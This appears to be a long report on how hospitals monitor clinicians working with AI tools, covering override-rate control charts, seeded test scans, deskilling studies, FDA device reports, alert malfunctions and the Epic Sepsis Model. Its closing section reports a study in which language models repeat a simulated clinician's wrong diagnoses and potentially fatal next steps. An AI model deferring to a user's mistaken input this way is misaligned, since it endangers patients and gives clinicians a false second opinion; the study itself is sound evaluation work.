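Reading time is more useful when the hospital compares scans with and without AI marks. A fall across all scans may only mean that staff have learned the software, whereas a fall only in unmarked scans could mean that radiologists have stopped searching them. Even then, the radiologists may have learned correctly that these scans are nearly always normal.

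Disagreement between readers is informative only if the second reader sees neither the AI's output nor the first reader's decision. Two radiologists who defer to the same wrong mark will agree with each other. Screening programmes that use AI to reduce the number of readings can also lose this information. In the MASAI trial, about nine-tenths of the examinations in the AI arm had only one reader, so there was no second opinion to compare.

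Patients care about outcomes, but outcomes come late and have many causes. A cancer that the team misses at screening may not be found for two years, and by then the software and half of the staff may have changed.

### A control chart for overrides

A hospital needs a way to tell a real change from ordinary weekly variation. One common method is a control chart, which plots a measure over time between limits that chance alone should rarely cross. For a proportion, the usual limits lie three standard errors on either side of the mean:

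**limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here, p is the average override rate and n is the number of recommendations a week. If clinicians reject 10% of 200 weekly recommendations on average, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the limits are about 3.6% and 16.4%. The hospital would investigate a week with seven or fewer overrides, or with 33 or more. If nothing has changed, this should happen in only about three weeks in a thousand.

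The chart can be slow to show a change. If the true override rate halves to 5%, each week's rate has about a 21% chance of falling below the lower limit, so the hospital would wait nearly five weeks on average for the first signal. The calculation assumes that overrides are independent. If two sceptical doctors account for most of them, the rate may cross a limit whenever both are on holiday. The hospital can reduce this problem by setting the limits from the variation it observed in normal weeks.

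A fall below the lower limit doesn't tell the hospital whether the team has improved. Suppose the system is wrong in 20% of its recommendations, and clinicians reject half of those and never reject a correct one. The override rate is 10%, and if clinicians make the right decision whenever they reject wrong advice, the team is right 90% of the time. Two quite different changes would each reduce the override rate to 3%:

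| | System's error rate | Share of errors clinicians reject | Override rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| A better model | 6% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Less attentive clinicians | 20% | 15% | 3% | 83% |

To distinguish them, the hospital needs a reference standard, a trustworthy way to establish the right answer, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or an independent expert's reading. Without one, a target for the override rate could do harm. Managers who tell clinicians to override less, or more, may reach the target without improving decisions.

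### How long it takes to find known errors

A radiology department that reads 1,000 scans a week with software that is wrong on 2% of them has 20 AI errors a week, but nobody knows which scans they are on. If an independent radiologist rereads a random 10% of the scans without seeing the AI's output, the department will find about two of these errors a week and can check whether the first radiologist followed the AI or got the case right.

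The number of known errors it needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. For a fall in r2 from p1 to p2, whose average is m, a standard formula is:

**errors needed in each period = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²**

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. For a fall from 60% to 40%, the department needs data on about 97 errors in each period. At two errors a week, that takes 48 or 49 weeks, so it needs nearly a year for the baseline and nearly another year after the change. With 20 AI errors a week, a 20-point fall in r2 means four more wrong decisions a week, or more than 190 by the end of the second period.

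Rereading every scan would shorten each period to about five weeks but double the number of readings. The department could instead reread more of the kinds of scan on which errors are likely, and weight the results to match the normal mix of scans. It would include scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed, because rereading only disagreements would miss the errors that matter most here, those made when a radiologist follows wrong advice from the AI.

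The second reader can be wrong too. If both the AI and the second reader miss a subtle tumour, the department won't count it as an AI error. The errors the department identifies will tend to be the more obvious ones, so its estimate of r2 will probably be too high. Biopsies and follow-up can correct some of these mistakes, but usually much later.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known answer that the hospital places in the normal workflow to test the team. The idea comes from airport security, where threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners are supposed to respond as if the threat were real, and then learn whether they caught an artificial one. Supervisors can therefore measure how often screeners detect threats, even though real bombs are far too rare to provide a detection rate.

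A radiology department could do something similar with old, anonymised scans that the software misread and whose diagnoses are now certain. It would mix them into the day's list with the software's original output. Using the product's own mistakes would keep the test realistic, provided that the current version still makes them. The department should include both false marks and missed lesions.

If the department in the earlier example seeded ten AI errors a week, it would have 97 in about ten weeks instead of nearly a year, and its radiologists would read about 1% more scans. Because the right answers are already known, the department can tell radiologists immediately whether they were misled, feedback they rarely get in ordinary work. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, experiencing the aid's misses made students much better at noticing the next one, so seeded cases might improve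 the team as well as test it.

That benefit also complicates the measurement. Ten seeded errors would raise the error rate that radiologists encounter from 2% to about 3%, and knowing about the tests might make them more suspicious of the software. The measured r2 would describe a team working with seeded cases and might fall after the tests stopped. Radiologists might also recognise old scans by their image quality or missing history and take special care with them.

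The added workload is a common-sense objection to test cases, especially where a hospital bought the software because it was short of radiologists. One extra scan in a hundred may be acceptable, but in specialties where clinicians have to talk to and examine patients, a realistic test case would need an actor and far more time.

Staff may also object to being deceived. A hospital can partly address this by announcing the programme in advance, without identifying the cases, and by agreeing not to use the results for discipline. Individual scores would be too imprecise for that anyway. If ten radiologists share ten seeded errors a week, each sees about 50 a year, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

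The most serious objection to seeding test scans is the risk to real patients. A seeded scan can delay an urgent one, and a report on an invented patient can reach a ward or enter someone's record. A radiologist who suspects a test may also hesitate to phone in a real emergency. The hospital would need software that intercepts every seeded report before it leaves the department, and staff would have to treat every case as real until told otherwise.

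Changing the AI's advice about a current patient is much harder to defend. An invented sepsis alert could lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and suppressing a real one could delay treatment. Simulation is the safer way to test how staff respond to errors in ward alerts. Ong and colleagues propose simulations of AI failure and unannounced "surprise breaks", when clinicians must work without AI. As with seeding, staff don't know when the test will come, but the breaks test whether clinicians can manage without the AI, not whether they catch its mistakes.

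### When treatment hides whether an alert was right

Even outcomes can be a misleading reference standard, because the team's response to an alert can change them. Suppose a system warns of sepsis in 100 patients, and 40 of them would develop it without early treatment. Staff treat all 100 patients promptly and prevent sepsis in 25. The records then show 15 cases of sepsis after 100 alerts, so the alerts appear right 15% of the time instead of 40%.

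The system looks worse when staff respond well to its alerts. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a useful alert. Retraining the model on the same records might make it less likely to flag later patients with the same early signs, because most similar patients had apparently recovered without developing sepsis.

An alert can also look right because staff order more tests after it, and so diagnose mild cases that they would not have recorded otherwise. The two effects can occur together, so the hospital can't assume that its figures are too low.

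Hospitals can get a cleaner baseline by running the system silently before activation, with its alerts hidden from everyone treating the patients. El Arab and colleagues include these silent trials among the checks hospitals can make before full use. The baseline will become less relevant as patients and treatment change. Clinicians can also review a sample of alerts using only what was known before treatment, although experts may disagree about whether sepsis was developing.

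Randomly withholding some alerts would give the clearest answer, because staff would treat those patients as they would without the system. Withholding them would be hard to justify if the hospital already had good evidence that the alerts save lives. If that evidence is missing, as it was when many hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a randomised comparison may be easier to defend than using alerts of unknown value for every patient.

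### Endoscopists' detection without AI

Clinicians' performance can drift too. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines AI-induced deskilling as a decline in clinicians' existing skills because automation gives them less independent practice. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a survey of US health-care workers were concerned about losing skills through overreliance on AI. But Sánchez's literature review found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss.

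*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in the job.

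The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The clinical importance of the fall is uncertain, because the number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy hardly changed. With AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was more than the 22.4% they achieved without it in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, if exposure to it had made the endoscopists in the control group worse at finding adenomas on their own. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,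 replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before. A six-point fall would also explain less than half of the 14-point difference that Repici and colleagues found.

The study was not randomised, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies analysed rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or haste could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how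 long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in a later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

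| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. But for the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval allows a fall of about five points, so the trial can't exclude a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. Both groups also spent longer on the examination with AI, which shows why time is hard to interpret. They may have searched more carefully or spent the extra minutes on false marks.

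The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish endoscopists still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the problem would be reduced vigilance rather than lost skill, and a few weeks without AI might reverse it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 endoscopists, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Those with high detection rates kept improving without AI, and the others did not change significantly. Experience gained over the three years could have hidden a loss.

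In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians who practise one task less may be shifting their attention to other tasks, which is not necessarily harmful. That is plausible, but the Polish data don't show that anything else improved. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

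### Measuring and maintaining unaided skill

Unaided skill matters even in hospitals that expect to use AI every day, because the system may fail or go offline, and because clinicians who can't interpret a scan themselves will struggle to catch its mistakes. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

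Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians practise without AI for a minimum amount of time and be benchmarked regularly. They point out that the UK's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly, whereas most doctors face no comparable test after their specialty exams. They also suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they are competent without it, because trainees may never learn a skill that AI performs for them.

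If AI helps, patients seen during unaided practice lose that benefit. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. On those figures, switching the AI off for one colonoscopy in 20 would mean finding adenomas in about four fewer patients per thousand. That may be acceptable for maintaining a skill, but none of these proposals establishes how much practice is enough.

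Routine cases are also a weak test of an individual. A hospital would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies in each period to detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist's results, using the formula applied earlier to AI errors. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 40 each before AI was introduced. Audits of real cases can reveal a decline across a large department, but a standard set of test cases is more practical for individuals.

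Aviation is the usual model for these proposals. Ong and colleagues note that airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions are easy, and that European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. But they also describe the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco, in which the pilots relied on an automatic throttle they had set up wrongly. Decades of attention to manual skill had reduced the problem but had not eliminated it.

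### When to revalidate

Revalidation means repeating the validation on a schedule or after a defined change. Hospitals should choose the triggers before they start using a system, when nobody yet has a reason to explain a bad result away. The following events would each cast doubt on earlier results:

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| A new software version or alert threshold | The system may make different errors, which users have not learned to recognise |
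| New scanners, laboratory methods or record systems | The system may receive data unlike those in the original test |
| A new patient group or use | Both the system and its users may be less accurate |
| A change in workflow, such as removing the second reader | Fewer people may be in a position to catch an error |
| High staff turnover or a new group of users | The new users may rely on the system more or less than those tested |
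| An unexplained signal in the monitoring data | Users may have changed how they respond to advice |
| A serious incident involving wrong advice or a missed finding | The team may have a weakness that the original test did not cover |
| A fall in unaided performance | Clinicians may be less able to check the system |

Not every trigger calls for a new reader study. A hospital with five independent control charts would get a false alarm about every year and a half. After an unexplained signal, the hospital should first check for missing data, a software update or a change in patients. If the cause remains unclear, a few weeks of extra second readings or seeded cases may be enough to show whether r1 or r2 has fallen. If a new version of the AI makes different kinds of error, the hospital should test it more fully before clinicians use it on patients.

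The hospital also has to decide what to do if the team fails. It could restrict the system to certain patients, restore the second reader, return to the previous version or switch the system off. Someone needs the authority to make these changes quickly, and clinicians need to be able to work safely in the meantime.

Hospitals still need a fixed date for revalidation, because slow drift may not trigger it. If a hospital recalculates its average override rate every few months, a gradual decline becomes part of the new average and the weekly figures stay within the limits. Keeping the baseline from the original validation makes the decline easier to see, but the override rate would not change if clinicians slowly became less attentive to scans without marks.

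## What surveillance and retesting have found

There is little evidence on monitoring clinicians and AI as a team. Most evidence from checks after deployment comes from adverse event reports, older alert software and one widely used sepsis model.

### From the bedside to the FDA's database

The FDA keeps reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers and importers must also report malfunctions that could contribute to one, but reporting these is optional for hospitals. Manufacturers have 30 days to report after learning of the problem. Clinicians and patients can also report voluntarily.

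Omission errors are especially likely to go unreported because, as Karraz and Shahin argue, they leave no wrong advice on record. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons for under-reporting that include failing to connect an event with a device, not knowing how to report, and a culture of not reporting. Even a hospital that suspects the software may decide it has nothing to report, because a product that finds 90% of cancers has not obviously malfunctioned when it misses one of the other 10%.

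If, for example, clinicians eventually discovered half of the harmful omission errors, linked a fifth of those to the software and reported half of the errors they linked, the FDA would receive reports of only 5 in 100.

The reports that do arrive are often hard to interpret. Manufacturers submitted about nine in ten of the reports on machine-learning devices between January 2015 and October 2021, and some manufacturers blamed the user without discussing whether the design had contributed. The database also has no reliable marker for devices that use AI, so researchers have to compile lists of products and search for them by name.

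### What the reports contain

Such a search for that period finds 266 reports about 25 machine-learning devices. About 82% concerned the data going into the device, 11% its algorithm or other software, and 7% the way people used it. Little can be learned about AI from the 82% figure, because 184 of the reports concerned a single model of mammography machine, mostly for mechanical and similar faults.

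Patients were harmed more often in reports about how a device was used (10 of 18, or 56%) than in reports about the device itself (33 of 248, or 13%), a relative risk of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This may overstate the relative danger of use problems, because a hospital may report a broken scanner whether or not it hurts anyone, but may only recognise a use problem once a patient has been harmed.

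Few of the 18 resemble the interaction failures in reader studies. Some users chose the wrong settings, and one accidentally moved the target of a radiotherapy plan while working on a small laptop. Five consumers got a "normal" reading from a home heart monitor while having a heart attack. The monitor detects rhythm disorders, not heart attacks, and at least one of the five delayed seeking care. Only one of the 266 reports concerned computer-assisted detection software. Such software readily misleads readers in experiments, so its failures seem more likely to be under-reported than rare.

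Medical device reports often don't make clear whether AI contributed to the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and classified 108 (25%) as possibly related to AI. Another 148 (35%) contained too little information to decide.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events across 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All involved just 36 devices. The other 655 may be safe, rarely used or poorly reported, and telling which would require data on how often clinicians use each device.

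Cohen (2025) examined the reports on about 950 devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* and judged the existing system insufficient for assessing their safety. For example, a home glucose meter had 275 reports, of which 231 were labelled "malfunction". Many of these were user errors, and in one case the person had used expired test strips. Counting the labels would therefore mean blaming the device for its users' mistakes, although anyone who relied on manufacturers' explanations might blame users for the device's faults.

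Regulators and manufacturers do act on some faults. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that 60 AI-enabled devices had been involved in 182 recall events by November 2024. But these figures don't show how many of the recalls, if any, resulted from how clinicians responded to the AI's advice.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Hospitals have a longer record with alerts built from simple rules. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used each rule's normal pattern to estimate how many alerts it should have produced, then compared that estimate with the actual number.

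| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule did not | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, in a demonstration more than three years later |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by mistake | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | In a review of alert volumes, after the alert had resumed |
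| All reminders | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | An outside service that classified drugs failed | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

The amiodarone failure was hard to notice because it was gradual. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so nothing changed at first. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A control chart with a regularly updated baseline could have missed this decline, though it should have caught the abrupt loss of the lead alert.

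The investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause of the lead failure. The log in which staff were supposed to record every change had no entry for that rule since 2006, and a fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the edits. The tapes showed that the rule had acquired conditions on sex and smoking status with no values filled in, so no child could ever meet them.

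Users were good at noticing absurd alerts, such as a reminder to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, but poor at noticing missing ones, much like the mammography readers tested by Taib and colleagues. Nothing alerts a doctor who relies on a reminder to order lead tests when that reminder stops. The investigators did not measure how many children went untested as a result. The number affected would be much smaller than the number of missing alerts, because one child could trigger the same alert several times.

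Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, nine through ongoing testing and six through reports on the software's performance. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't establish how common malfunctions are. It does suggest that many hospitals depended on user reports, the method least likely to reveal a missing alert.

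Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, so the problem was not limited to one hospital's home-made system. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine more cases in which the rules mishandled the way a patient takes a drug, with both false and missing alerts.

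The 2016 investigators recommended retesting existing rules as well as new ones after every major upgrade, and that someone other than the rule's author do the testing. That would probably have caught the lead failure, if the test cases had included a two-year-old who needed a lead test. The amiodarone failure began with a change to a drug code in another part of the system, so a hospital would also have to retest after such changes.

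### Judging whether an override was right

Clinicians override many medication alerts, but a high override rate can mean that the alerts are bad. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* names malfunctions as one cause of overrides. Software releases, new clinical advice and changes in workflow can make a useful alert wrong.

The antiplatelet failure shows how much faulty alerts could raise the override rate. Doctors received 94,343 alerts in those 19 days, when about 24,751 would have been expected. Suppose all the expected alerts were correct and all the extra ones wrong, and that doctors accepted half of the correct alerts and rejected every wrong one. Their override rate would have risen from 50% to 87% without any change in their judgement, and 85% of their rejections would have been right. A manager who saw only the override rate might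 have concluded that the doctors needed training.

Reviewers need the patient's record as well as the alert log to judge overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, used medication orders, alerts and medical records to assess both whether an alert was clinically appropriate and how the physician responded. If doctors reject inappropriate alerts, the hospital should fix or remove those alerts, but if they reject appropriate ones, they are under-relying on the system, possibly because of the inappropriate alerts.

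### Testing prescribing systems every year

One of the clearest examples of repeated testing after deployment is a simulation that checks whether a hospital's prescribing software warns about dangerous orders. The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that publishes hospital ratings, runs the simulation, and hospitals take it voluntarily as part of an annual survey.

A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into its record system. A clinician enters test medication orders, most of which come from real cases in which a drug injured or killed someone, and records whether the software warns about or blocks each one. The score is the share of dangerous orders that trigger a correct response.

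The set also includes harmless orders, so that a hospital can't score well by having its software warn about everything. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on those orders or take more than six hours to finish the test, but this affects fewer than 1% of hospitals a year. Most finish in two to three hours.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals.

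| Part of the test | Average score, 2009 | Average score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and age | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergies only | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Scores improved, but after a decade the average system still failed to respond properly to about a third of the dangerous orders. Basic checks became fairly reliable, but advanced checks, which have to combine an order with other facts about the patient, missed more than half.

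It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from testing, because there was no comparison group of untested hospitals and federal incentives encouraged hospitals to adopt better software during the same years. The number of participating hospitals also grew from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018, so the averages for those years describe largely different hospitals. Classen and colleagues think that hospitals that volunteer probably care more about safety than others do, in which case hospitals nationally performed worse than these averages.

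Much of the variation in scores seems to come from how each hospital sets up its software. The choice of vendor explained only about 10% of the variation, and adding hospital characteristics such as size and location raised that to 15%. For each of the nine leading vendors, at least one hospital achieved a perfect score. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, published in 2026, likewise reports that one vendor's drug-safety product scored 94% with every function enabled. Some hospitals may have switched alerts off deliberately to spare their staff, and they would lose marks for this even if it reduced alert fatigue.

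Higher scores seem to go with safer care. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* cites an earlier study by Leung and colleagues that linked every 5% rise in score to a 43% lower rate of preventable harm from drugs. That difference is too large to come from better alerts alone. If 5% meant 5 percentage points and the link held over time, the national rise of 11.7 points would have cut preventable harm by about 73%. Hospitals with high scores probably do other things well too.

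The test covers only the software, which is its main limitation for assessing a human-AI team. The clinician who enters the orders is running a test, and nobody records what an ordinary doctor would do after seeing the warning. A hospital could score 100% even if its doctors dismissed every alert. Adding seeded cases for prescribers would address this but take far longer than an afternoon.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

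Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of US hospitals use, released its sepsis model in 2018. The company had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Many hospitals had already adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in the study described earlier, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

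The Michigan researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, whereas the researchers found 0.63.

The difference lay largely in what counted as a successful prediction. Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after treatment had begun, so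 only its lower figure measures early warning. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

Michigan's result did not hold equally at every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, and those hospitals arguably most need a warning system.

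Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. The first multicentre evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), came out more than three years later and covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran in the background. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

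The comparison may slightly favour the new version. Its alerts could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Rates of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests the bias was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many or far too few alerts.

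Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases in advance (0.70 × 0.60). That is still better than the third that the first version caught there in 2021, with a similar share of false alarms, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

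Before deciding whether to use the second version, Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran it on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff ordered a lactate test, which often means that someone already suspects sepsis. Cutting off the predictions at blood cultures or antibiotics caused no such drop. A hospital that wants to know how much warning the model will give therefore has to choose both the definition and the cut-off carefully.

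Independent testing revealed the first version's weakness and confirmed that the second was more accurate, but hospitals were slow to switch. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The evaluations compare the model's timing with the clinicians' orders, but do not measure how often nurses and doctors acted on correct alerts or dismissed false ones. The 2026 multicentre study was also not designed to test whether fewer patients died.

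### Who has to monitor now

In the United States, manufacturers' firmest duty is still to report individual adverse events. These reports include use errors that someone has linked to harm, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody has to count the cases in which clinicians handled the AI's advice correctly.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The topics included human-AI interaction, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request did not communicate new guidance or expectations, so it created no duty to collect data on users.

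European law goes further on paper. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, manufacturers must actively collect and analyse data on a device's safety and performance throughout its life. The regulation's definition of an incident includes use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. That would cover errors caused by a confusing screen, but whether it covers a clinician who understands the screen and accepts a wrong diagnosis is less clear.

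The guidance available to hospitals is mostly advisory. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance. It recommends continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of AI safety events and staff training. AHRQ advises hospitals to compare a system's real-world performance with the vendor's figures or the original validation, and to train risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm or make the source of harm harder to identify. Such a comparison would have revealed the sepsis model's shortfall much earlier, but it would not have shown whether clinicians caught the model's mistakes.

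## Language models that change and answer open questions

A mammography detector marks suspicious areas, and Epic's sepsis model produces a risk score. The same general-purpose language model can suggest a diagnosis, summarise a hospital stay and draft a letter to the patient. Validation, training and monitoring developed around narrower products, and they depend on four assumptions that do not hold for such a model.

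| Assumption | What happens with a language model |
|---|---|
| The task is fixed | Users can type any question, and one conversation may cover several tasks |
| The output is repeatable | The same case can produce different answers on different runs |
| The version is known | Answers can change when someone alters the model, its instructions or the documents it searches |
| The advice does not depend on the user | An opinion that the clinician types into the question can change the answer |

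Many medical products run on a foundation model, a large general model that another company develops and updates. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that a hospital may not always know when a vendor has changed the model. A hospital can restrict a tool to discharge summaries, and a manufacturer can negotiate advance notice of updates, but neither has much control over what clinicians type.

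### How a clinician's opinion steers the model

Lopez and colleagues measured that influence using 61 Case Records from the New England Journal of Medicine, which are detailed accounts of real patients whose final diagnosis is known. They tested 21 variants of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. Many variants differed only in how much computation, or "reasoning", the model used before answering.

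Each model first worked from the case alone, then from the case and an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, which included the right diagnosis. In a third condition, the list came from a simulated inexperienced clinician. That list left out the right diagnosis and proposed next steps that such a clinician might suggest, some of them dangerous.

On average, the models included the right diagnosis in their answers 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's list and 5.4 points less often with the misleading list. The drop with the misleading list was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro had almost no drop. More reasoning reduced the drop for GPT-5 from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

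Part of the gain from the expert's list probably came from copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. They had told the models to do their own analysis, but the share of answers that matched at least three of the expert's diagnoses still rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. A clinician who gets their own idea back this way may mistake it for an independent second opinion.

Clinicians then used a World Health Organization scale to grade how much harm the misleading next steps could cause. The table shows the share of these steps that the models repeated.

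| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average of 21 variants | Average after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The filter ran each query 20 times and kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. It removed most of the potentially fatal recommendations, but it multiplies the computation needed and might discard a good idea that appears only occasionally.

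The unfiltered percentages probably overstate the clinician's influence. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps, yet its overlap with the misleading list rose by about half a point at most. It must therefore have repeated many of those steps only rarely, or repeated steps it would have proposed anyway. The percentages for potentially fatal steps are consistent with a total of only 27 recommendations, so a few cases could shift them noticeably.

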